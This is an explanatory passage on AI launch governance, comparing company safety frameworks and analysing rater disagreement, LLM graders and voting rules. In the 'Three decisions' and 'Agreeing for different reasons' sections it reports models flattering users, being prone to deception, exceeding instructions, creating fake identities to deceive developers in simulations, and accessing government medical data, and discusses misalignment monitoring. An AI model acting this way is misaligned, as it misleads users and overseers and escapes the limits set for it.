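When the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the chief executive and the officer also need explicit approval from both the board and the trust. Suppose the invented company finds that its chatbot's drug advice is dangerous, but argues that one more such chatbot will hardly matter because rival chatbots already give the same advice without a dose checker. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive could not launch on that argument without both approvals.

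Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be right, but almost any company can make this argument at almost any time, which is a good reason to make it harder to use. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role", which weakens the approval rule. Presumably the chief executive and the officer do, at least at first, and they would then have to refer their own decision to those above them.

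OpenAI has a similar provision but doesn't require the extra approval. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic gives outsiders more input than OpenAI does, but they still have no vote. Anthropic must get a full external review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but doesn't have to wait for them before deciding.

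Employees have some influence too. At least 200 of them see the unredacted final report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies, including these two. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that took part in decisions. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", which doesn't specify who is involved.

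Meta's framework was clearer about the decision itself, which a leadership team made. Meta promised to consult outside experts "where relevant" but had no standing body to challenge the leadership. Neither company gave its board much of a role.

The table compares the four procedures. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta reflect the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
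| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts | In-house experts, usually some outsiders | Not specified | Staff from several fields, sometimes outside experts |
| Who can object? | The advisory group and employees | Employees, and external reviewers in public | Not specified | No standing body |
| Who can delay a launch? | Leadership or the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board or trust in marginal-risk cases | Not specified | Leadership team |
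| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function | Leadership team |
| Who can overrule a decision to launch? | The board | The board or trust, in marginal-risk cases | Not specified | Not specified |
| Does anyone outside have a vote? | No | No, unless one counts the trust | No sign of one | No |

None of the four gives users, parents, clinicians or civil-liberties groups a vote. Of the five parties in the hypothetical chatbot example, only the product team and the lawyers would normally work at the company.

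### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and firm commitments score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more checked the results for consistency.

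Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

These are scores for documents. A careful company that writes little down does badly, and a careless one that promises a lot does well. The method also rewards having a process without testing whether the process is any good. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy from May 2025, which it has since replaced. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the paper discloses.)

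All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, with 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area of risk. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, gave figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But a risk tolerance also has to include the probability of such harm that the company would accept, and no company gave one. Hardly any described asking outsiders, let alone the public, how much risk was acceptable.

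This gives the person who decides a lot of discretion. Suppose two executives at the invented company read the same report, which puts the chance of a fatal overdose at one in 400,000 drug conversations, and one launches while the other refuses. If the company has never stated a tolerance, neither has broken a rule, and an outsider can't tell which of them followed company policy.

The findings on vetoes are more mixed. Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure for go/no-go decisions, the strongest part of their decision-making, and a reader can often find out who signs off on a launch. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over those steps. No company scored above 50% for having people whose role is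 to challenge management, and seven scored 10% or less.

Wording can also weaken over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Some policies have improved, however. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's current rules for external reviewers make much of that commitment.

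### Three decisions

Most disputed harms never reach these procedures. In April 2025, ten days after publishing the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In May, OpenAI reported that its automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

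Flattery was not one of the three areas of risk that the Preparedness Framework tracks, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The testers could therefore offer a vague worry against several good measurements. Expert testers probably feel uneasy about plenty of updates that turn out fine, so it was less obvious at the time that the company should have listened. The fault was that nobody had decided beforehand how much weight to give an objection without measurements behind it. OpenAI later said it would let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

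Meta went wrong at an earlier stage, when it wrote down what counted as acceptable. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document that told Meta's staff and contractors which chatbot replies to allow. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, the document had been approved by legal, public policy and engineering staff and by the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

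This process was formally broader than one executive deciding alone, but all the approvers worked for Meta. A child-safety group would have quickly objected to those passages. Several reviewers can also be less reliable than one if each assumes that someone else has read the document closely. It is not publicly known whether that happened at Meta. For the invented chatbot, sign-off from the product team and the lawyers would look thorough but leave out everyone likely to spot the problem.

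In the third case, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the company's head of safety systems, cited in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task. News of the decision came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which was bad timing for the company.

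Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that it should not have been OpenAI's to make. A company has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not. He also doubts that OpenAI has earned much trust, since it had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and reportedly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

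A veto matters only when a company wants to launch something it shouldn't, so it doesn't answer Jackson to say that the company got this one right without any government. A better reply is that a regulator would need people who are good at reading alignment tests, and many of them work for AI companies. A regulator would also have to choose a threshold, and the case shows how hard that is. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. No published figure explains why one model was acceptable and the other was not. OpenAI's framework calls for "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception in a case that rests on a model's values, and the people deciding judge what is sufficient.

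### Agreeing for different reasons

A company and an outside reviewer that reach the same verdict may agree on little else. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

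But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

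METR's reason for agreeing will stop holding sooner than the verdict does. Good safeguards might keep a more capable model safe too, but if models are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, each improvement takes away some of the reassurance. Simply counting opinions would give two votes for "low risk" and hide this difference. Under its policy, Anthropic at least asks external reviewers to assess a report's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

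The same could easily happen with the chatbot. The product team might support a launch because the chatbot passed the crisis test, while the clinicians might support it because only 5,000 people will have access at first. When the company opens the chatbot to five million people, the clinicians' reason no longer applies, though the product team's still does. A company should therefore record why each party agreed and what would change its mind. OpenAI's written justification, which lists the conditions under which it would stop holding, is a sensible model.

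### Should one person decide?

The best argument for a single decider is that everyone knows whom to blame. So many people approved Meta's chatbot standards that it is hard to say whose decision they were. One person can also act quickly, and on evidence that fits no criterion, such as a tester's feeling that something is off. A committee in which every member must agree may never launch anything, so OpenAI's rule against filibusters makes some sense.

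The argument only works if outsiders can see who decided and why. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle areas such as cyberattacks and biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The arrangement has some merit, because colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while a specialist who works beside the engineers may be heard sooner. But regulators, reporters and staff could all point to a named team when something went wrong. The Next Web also raises the concern that no single team now sees all the risks together. The chief executive still makes the final decision, but can more easily excuse a bad one when the advice came in separate pieces.

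The first argument against a single decider is financial. A chief executive answers to investors, which is one reason the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed companies setting thresholds alone. A chief executive may also choose the advisers, as OpenAI's does, and can stop reappointing those who object too often. A single decider's own view of harm can also settle the dispute in advance. In the chatbot case, if the chief executive thinks that refusing an adult's question is harmless, the civil-liberties group has lost before anyone runs a test. A clinician deciding alone would create the same problem for a different group.

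Giving other people a veto helps with some of this, but it also blocks more sound launches. Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of bad launches and wrongly blocks 10% of sound ones. If five such reviewers each have a veto and err independently, together they will block 97% of bad launches and 41% of sound ones. In practice their errors would not be independent, because they would all be reading the same test report, so five vetoes would block fewer bad launches and fewer sound ones than these figures suggest.

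A reasonable compromise for the invented company is to let the chief executive decide, but to let one other person hold a launch until the board has ruled on a written objection. That person should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, perhaps a clinician who reports to the board. The child-safety and civil-liberties groups would still have no vote, but they would know where to send their objections. The board would need a deadline for its ruling so that the product team knows how long a hold can last.

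## How raters' disagreements become a test score

Once someone has ruled on the disputed clauses, testers can use the definition of harm to calculate a percentage, as they did in the crisis-referral test. This time the chatbot answers 1,000 prompts about suicide, drugs and sex, and several raters label each reply. To keep the raters consistent, policy staff write a rating guide with examples of replies that pass and fail. Testers also need a rule for combining the labels on each reply, which is usually that a reply counts as harmful if more than half the raters flagged it. The harm rate is the share of replies that count as harmful.

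The choice of prompts affects the result as much as the choice of raters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 mental health experts helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. The share of suicide-related test replies that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's tests include high-risk prompts, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* notes, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in real conversations about suicide. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested difficult requests from real use and from people trying to break the model, and also measured needless refusals.

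### One set of labels, two harm rates

Suppose 20 raters, in four demographic groups of five, each label the same 1,000 chatbot outputs, and the company will launch only if the harm rate is 8% or less. If the company counts an output as harmful when more than half of all the raters flag it, 50 outputs count, so the rate is 5% and the chatbot passes. If a majority in at least one group is enough, 120 outputs count, so the rate is 12% and the chatbot fails.

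Three of the outputs show how this happens:

| Output | Flags from groups A, B, C and D | Total | Majority of all raters | Majority of any group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong dose of a painkiller | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 19 of 20 | Harmful | Harmful |
| A joke about addicts | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 7 of 20 | Safe | Harmful |
| Advice on spacing doses of MDMA | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 of 20 | Safe | Safe |

The any-group rule can never give a lower harm rate than majority labelling. The overall share of flags is an average of the groups' shares, so if it is above half, at least one group's share must be too. The 120 outputs therefore include the 50, and the dispute is over the other 70. Majority labelling records those 70 as safe, so readers of the results cannot tell them apart from outputs that no rater flagged. Both rules count the MDMA advice as safe, although more people objected to it than to the joke.

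### What larger panels found

Most rating tasks use three to five raters per item, too few to reveal a split between groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far more. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities to rate every one. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe in that rater's overall label. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 33% of the labels were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure". (A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India.)

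In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, and the reverse happened with 4%, so the experts' harm rate was 26 percentage points higher. A company that replaced its crowd with experts could therefore see its chatbot's safety score drop sharply even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

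Experts sometimes see less harm than other raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. Raters trained in safety policy had already labelled the images and passed many that the diverse panel considered biased. They passed fewer that the panel considered violent or sexually explicit.

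Rastogi and colleagues also simulated tests of ordinary size. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Among the 450 images in the bias category, they found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or about 5% to 6%. They had chosen the images because they split the trained raters, so a more typical set would probably contain fewer of them.

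The wording of the question also affected the scores. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that a woman's score had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's when raters judged how harmful an image was to themselves, and a 52% chance when they judged how harmful others would find it. The gap between the scores for self and others also differed for men and women. Few raters will be suicidal when they rate, so the chatbot's guide should ask them about harm to the user in the conversation rather than to themselves.

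Evidence on differences between countries is thinner. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the countries of their raters, and found eight. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, talked to chatbots and rated the replies. PRISM is a good source on what different people ask and prefer, but each person rated their own conversations, so it can't show whether two groups would disagree about the same reply.

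In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural region helped predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics. On average, it explained about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. Small average effects can still matter for a launch, because the harm rate counts outputs that cross a threshold. In most of the datasets where Saakyan and colleagues could compare several cultures, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one of four broad cultural groups. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church, flagged by all five raters from more traditional countries and none of the eight from secular countries.

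That 10% depends heavily on a cutoff. For each group *q*, the researchers estimated *H*, the probability that most people in the group would find the item unsafe. They then calculated

*S*(*q*) = *H*(*q*) × the product of (1 − *H*) for all the other groups,

and counted the item if *S* was above 0.5 for one group. Suppose each of the four groups has three raters, two in one group flag a reply and nobody else does. Their method gives *H* ≈ 0.69 for that group and 0.06 for each of the others, so *S* ≈ 0.57, and two flags out of twelve are enough. With a cutoff of 0.7 the reply no longer counts, and the overall share of such items falls to about 3%.

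People outside a group can also misjudge what its members consider harmful. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the group a message targeted with raters from outside it. The outsiders missed some harm that the group saw and saw harm in messages that the group considered benign.

### Alternatives to a simple majority

The easiest alternative is to report the full distribution of labels. The people approving the launch could then see, for instance, that more than half the raters flagged 5% of outputs and at least a quarter flagged 21%. An average score would hide this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The two groups' averages were identical, but the men all chose the second or third point on a five-point scale, while two women found the comment not offensive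 at all and one found it very offensive. (With four people in each group, this could easily be luck.) However, a distribution alone doesn't determine whether the system passes. If the company waits for the results before choosing what share of raters must flag an output for it to count as harmful, it can choose the share that lets it launch.

Weighting gives small groups more influence. Suppose 24 of 80 raters with no history of addiction flag a reply, as do 16 of 20 raters with one. 40% of all raters object, so the reply passes. If each group counts for half, the figure is (30% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 55%, and the reply fails. But each rater in the smaller group then counts as much as four in the larger one. If three of the 16 change their minds, the figure drops to 47.5% and the reply passes again. The 100 weighted raters give an estimate about as precise as 64 unweighted ones would.

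The weights also need a justification. Matching them to the chatbot's users, which sounds fair, would give people in crisis almost no influence. Becker's Behavioral Health reports an estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have sensitive mental health conversations.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for predicting the verdict of a chosen jury. A model first learns from past labels how each rater tends to judge. The company then allots the jury's seats, perhaps four to parents of teenagers, four to people in recovery and four to other adults. For each new output, the system draws raters who fit those seats, predicts their labels and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the averages.

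Anyone can see who has a seat on the jury and argue about it, but the jurors never see the output. A model predicts their ratings instead. On the PluriHarms prompts, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict a person's ratings from 100 of that person's other ratings. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 25 when it was given the crowd's average ratings. That supports modelling people individually, but 20 points is still a large error for a prompt near the middle of the scale. Random errors partly cancel out across a jury, but errors shared by all the parents on it do not. The method also needs many past labels from each juror, and the same two or three raters may fill the seats for people in recovery every time.

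Taking the most concerned group's label protects minorities best, but produces the most false alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses an even stricter rule, under which a turn in a conversation is unsafe if any one annotator flags it. This makes sense for a system meant to catch people at risk. But honest mistakes add up. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are harmless and each rater flags 10% of them by mistake, independently of the others. With four groups, the any-group rule gives these results:

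| Raters in each group | Harmless outputs that at least one group's majority flags |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 107 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 9 | 4 |

With three raters in each group, raters' mistakes alone would put the chatbot over its 8% limit. Adding groups would also put it over the limit, since ten groups of five would flag 82 harmless outputs.

The civil-liberties group would also object that if needless refusals are a harm too, the any-group rule has to apply to them. Parents might then flag any answer to a question about MDMA and other adults might flag any refusal, so no reply would pass. The rule is most useful for a few severe harms, such as a missed statement of suicidal intent, and with at least nine raters in each group. For everything else, a majority label published with the full distribution is better.

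### When a model grades the outputs

If twenty raters each label 1,000 outputs, every new version of the chatbot needs 20,000 labels, so developers increasingly use language models as graders. Occhipinti and colleagues compared ratings from 23 openly available models with 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. When the prompt didn't specify a point of view, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated raters.

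For several minority groups, telling models trained to follow instructions to answer as a member of the group made their scores match the group's less closely, especially on offensiveness. Black raters scored texts 0.05 above average on a 0-to-1 scale, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.08. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.04. The instructions seem to have produced a stereotype of who takes offense. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters and the texts weren't chatbot replies, so the strongest current graders may do better. In the study, though, larger models responded no better to these instructions than smaller ones.

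AI graders do best where people mostly agree. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models judging the quality of answers agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective measures, the figures were 58% and 66%. The match also depends on the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that it was closest on a scale from 0 to 5.

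Different graders can also give very different results. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to sort questions into safe, unsafe and "dual-use", meaning open to good or bad purposes. Of the questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, Llama called 81% safe, while Gemma called 13% safe and most of the others "dual-use". When the models judged replies to these questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice. The models agreed more about violence. Questions about drug doses probably resemble the regulated advice more than the violence, so a single model is probably an unreliable grader for the invented chatbot.

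Using a panel of models helps somewhat. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote among varied models beat any single one at labelling harmful election content. In *StereoTales* (2026), the average of 23 models' ratings of harmful stereotypes tracked human ratings better than any one model's ratings did. Both papers found that models agreed with each other more than people did. This agreement makes the panel's scores stable, but models with similar training can share a mistake, and their agreement can then make it look correct.

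High agreement with human raters can also be misleading. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of three models agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. Suppose a grader correctly labels 94% of harmful outputs and 94% of harmless ones, and human raters would flag 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 outputs. The grader flags 47 of those 50, but also 57 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured harm rate is then 10.4% instead of 5%, so the chatbot fails the 8% limit it would have passed with human raters.

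Testers can correct for this. If *m* is the rate the grader reports, *h* the share of harmful outputs it catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, the rate from human raters would be

(*m* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*) = (0.104 − 0.06) ÷ (0.94 − 0.06) = 0.05.

But testers need human labels to estimate *h* and *f*, so they still have to choose who does the labeling. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its graders against one annotator in each of seven countries, so that check can't reveal disagreement within a country.

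A more cautious approach is to use a model to select which outputs people should check. Saakyan and colleagues trained one to separate comments that a single cultural group found unsafe from comments that everyone found safe. It scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Flagging every comment would have scored about 0.67, so the model wouldn't yet save people much work.

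### Careless, confused or opposed

A company should find out why a group of raters disagrees with the others before giving its labels extra weight. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement: raters getting the task wrong, unclear instructions, and real differences in values. Better training helps with mistakes and a clearer guide helps with unclear instructions, but when values differ, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

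The researchers derived simple rules that approximated each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules derived from the expert labels. Some raters had flagged conversations because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Others had flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't specify whether such replies were safe.

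Some disagreements followed group lines. College-educated raters flagged a conversation in which the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough, while raters with less education accepted it. The groups might have different values, but the instructions may also have left unclear what counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between these two explanations is blurry, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side.

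Carelessness is easier to detect, but the usual checks can remove sincere raters too. Aroyo and colleagues excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The speed check seems sound, but the same-label check is riskier for the invented chatbot, because a parent who believes no chatbot should discuss drugs might honestly flag every drug conversation.

Patterns across many labels can help to show why raters disagree. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about 27% of the 525 replies they labelled. When they scored the prompts, their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Careless raters wouldn't produce such similar rankings, so these raters probably understood the task but had different thresholds for harm. By contrast, *Understanding LLM Behavior When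 Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) traces some disputes between its two annotators to obscure slurs that one of them didn't know.

For the 70 disputed outputs, the testers could run four checks:

- Show raters some of the outputs again a week later. Those who often contradict themselves are probably guessing or not paying attention.
- Ask raters what the user wanted and which message they are judging. Wrong answers point to confusion.
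- Rewrite the unclear parts of the guide and collect new labels, asking separately whether the reply breaks the guide and whether the rater thinks it harmful. If raters agree on the first question and still split on the second, the new wording has overruled someone's values.
- Recruit new raters from the same groups. If the same split comes back, it probably isn't an accident of who happened to be on the panel.

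Suppose 20 of the 70 came from raters who were judging the user's message, and another 15 from a vague sentence about hotline numbers. The other 35 remain after every check. The majority rate is still 5%, and the any-group rate falls from 12% to 8.5%. The chatbot still fails the any-group rule by five outputs, and better rating won't change that.

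## Combining stakeholders' views by vote

The raters still disagree about 35 outputs after all the checks, so the parties must agree on how many contested outputs to accept. The invented company asks each party how many it would tolerate per 10,000 conversations. The child-safety group answers 1, the clinicians 5, the lawyers 10, the civil-liberties group 40 and the product team 100.

### Mean or median

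The mean of the five answers is 31.2, and the median, or middle answer, is 10. If the product team says 1,000 instead of 100, the mean rises to 211.2 but the median stays at 10.

The product team could also exaggerate more carefully. If it really wants 100 and can guess the other answers, it can report 444 to bring the mean to 100. The child-safety group can't lower the mean nearly as much, because the lowest possible answer is 0, which would only reduce the original mean from 31.2 to 31. Averaging the logarithms of the answers gives the child-safety group the advantage instead. The result under that method is 11.5, and the group could cut it to 2.9 by answering 0.001.

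*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which three people rate a chatbot's reply. Two rate it 6 out of 10, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wants, but the median stays at 6. The median is "strategy-proof" here, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their view.

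This depends on the parties having single-peaked preferences, meaning that each party has a favorite number and likes the alternatives less and less as they move away from it in either direction. The product team can shift the median only by answering below 10, which would lower it. The clinicians and the child-safety group can shift it only by answering above 10, which would raise it. The median is already the number the lawyers want.

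Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that there are few alternatives. He considered rules that ask each voter only for a favorite option. If preferences are single-peaked, every such rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and treats all voters alike is a median, possibly with some fixed ballots added to the real ones. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters, so the chatbot panel could have up to four:

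| Fixed ballots | Resulting threshold | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | The highest number that three of the five parties would tolerate |
| Two at 0 | 5 | The highest number that four would tolerate |
| Four at 0 | 1 | The highest number that all five would tolerate |

A company can therefore make the rule more cautious without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. It should choose the fixed ballots before it sees the answers, since otherwise it could choose them to get the result it wanted.

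Whoever chooses the panel can shift the median by adding members who share their view. If the company adds its sales and marketing teams and both answer 100, the median of the seven answers rises to 40. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it would have been the same if the child-safety group had answered 9.

Launch criteria also usually involve more than one number, but Moulin noted that his result doesn't extend directly to two dimensions. If the panel separately takes the median tolerance for harmful outputs and for needless refusals, it may set two limits that no version of the chatbot can meet at once.

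### When majorities go in circles

Suppose the panel has to choose between full release (F), limited release to adults whose age the company has checked (L), and delay (D).

| Parties | Ranking | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product team and civil-liberties group | F > L > D | Any release is better than none. |
| Clinicians and child-safety group | L > D > F | A small trial would produce evidence, and a full release without it is too risky. |
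| Lawyers | D > F > L | They would rather wait, and they think a limited release would look like an admission of danger. |

Full release beats limited release by 3 votes to 2, limited release beats delay by 4 to 1, and delay beats full release by 3 to 2. Whatever the panel chooses, a majority would prefer something else, even though each party's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

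The person who sets the agenda can then choose the outcome. If the panel votes on two options and puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants a full release would have the panel vote first between limited release and delay.

The panel can't settle its disagreement by taking the median because these preferences aren't single-peaked in any order. When three options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but here each option is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about the simplest three-voter cycle.

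In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for any rankings the parties might have.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
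- **Weak Pareto:** if every party prefers limited release to delay, so does the group ranking.
- **Nondictatorship:** no single party's strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of full release against delay depends only on how the parties rank those two, and not on where they put limited release.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure can guarantee all five for every possible set of rankings. A vote can still work for some rankings. For example, if the lawyers ranked limited release second, the cycle would disappear and limited release would win.

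Most practical voting rules give up independence, and they can disagree badly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots. If the options are the three launch options, 4 voters rank them FLD, 4 FDL, 9 LDF, 4 DFL and 2 DLF. Three respectable rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | An option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. | Delay, with 25 points to 24 and 20 |
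| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its ballots pass to their next choice. | Full release, by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Options face each other in pairs, and the narrowest majority in a cycle is ignored. | Limited release |

A company that collects the ballots before choosing the voting rule can pick the rule that gives the result it wants. Whoever writes the ballot can also change the result. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, the 52% split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A company could split a majority for delay in the same way by listing "delay three months" and "delay six months" as separate options.

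Asking for scores instead of rankings gets around Arrow's theorem, because scores contain more information. But if the panel adds up the scores, the parties again have a reason to exaggerate.

### When the reasons contradict the verdict

A launch rule usually has several parts. Suppose the company blocks a launch if a type of output is a harm and its rate is too high. Three reviewers vote as follows:

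| Reviewer | Is it a harm? | Is the rate too high? | Block the launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three reviewers would launch, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for blocking. If the company publishes all three majority verdicts, it will launch a chatbot that fails the company's own rule.

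*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this a discursive dilemma. Its example is a court that must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The paper also shows that more reasons can make the conflict worse. Suppose the company can block the launch only if it also finds that no safeguard would fix the problem. If each reviewer rejects a different one of the three reasons, every reason wins by 2 to 1, so voting on the reasons would block the launch even though all three reviewers would approve it.

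List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure avoids this in every case if it accepts any rational set of individual judgments, treats all voters alike, and treats all propositions alike. They call a set of judgments rational if it is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows logically from its contents. Requiring a two-thirds majority on every question meets all three conditions, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

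The company could get out of the dilemma by dropping one of these requirements:

- It can vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows. Here the launch is blocked.
- It can vote only on the launch and leave the reasons open. Here the chatbot launches.
- It can let one person decide when the votes conflict, as many companies in effect do.
- It can accept only propositions with a very large majority and leave the others undecided.

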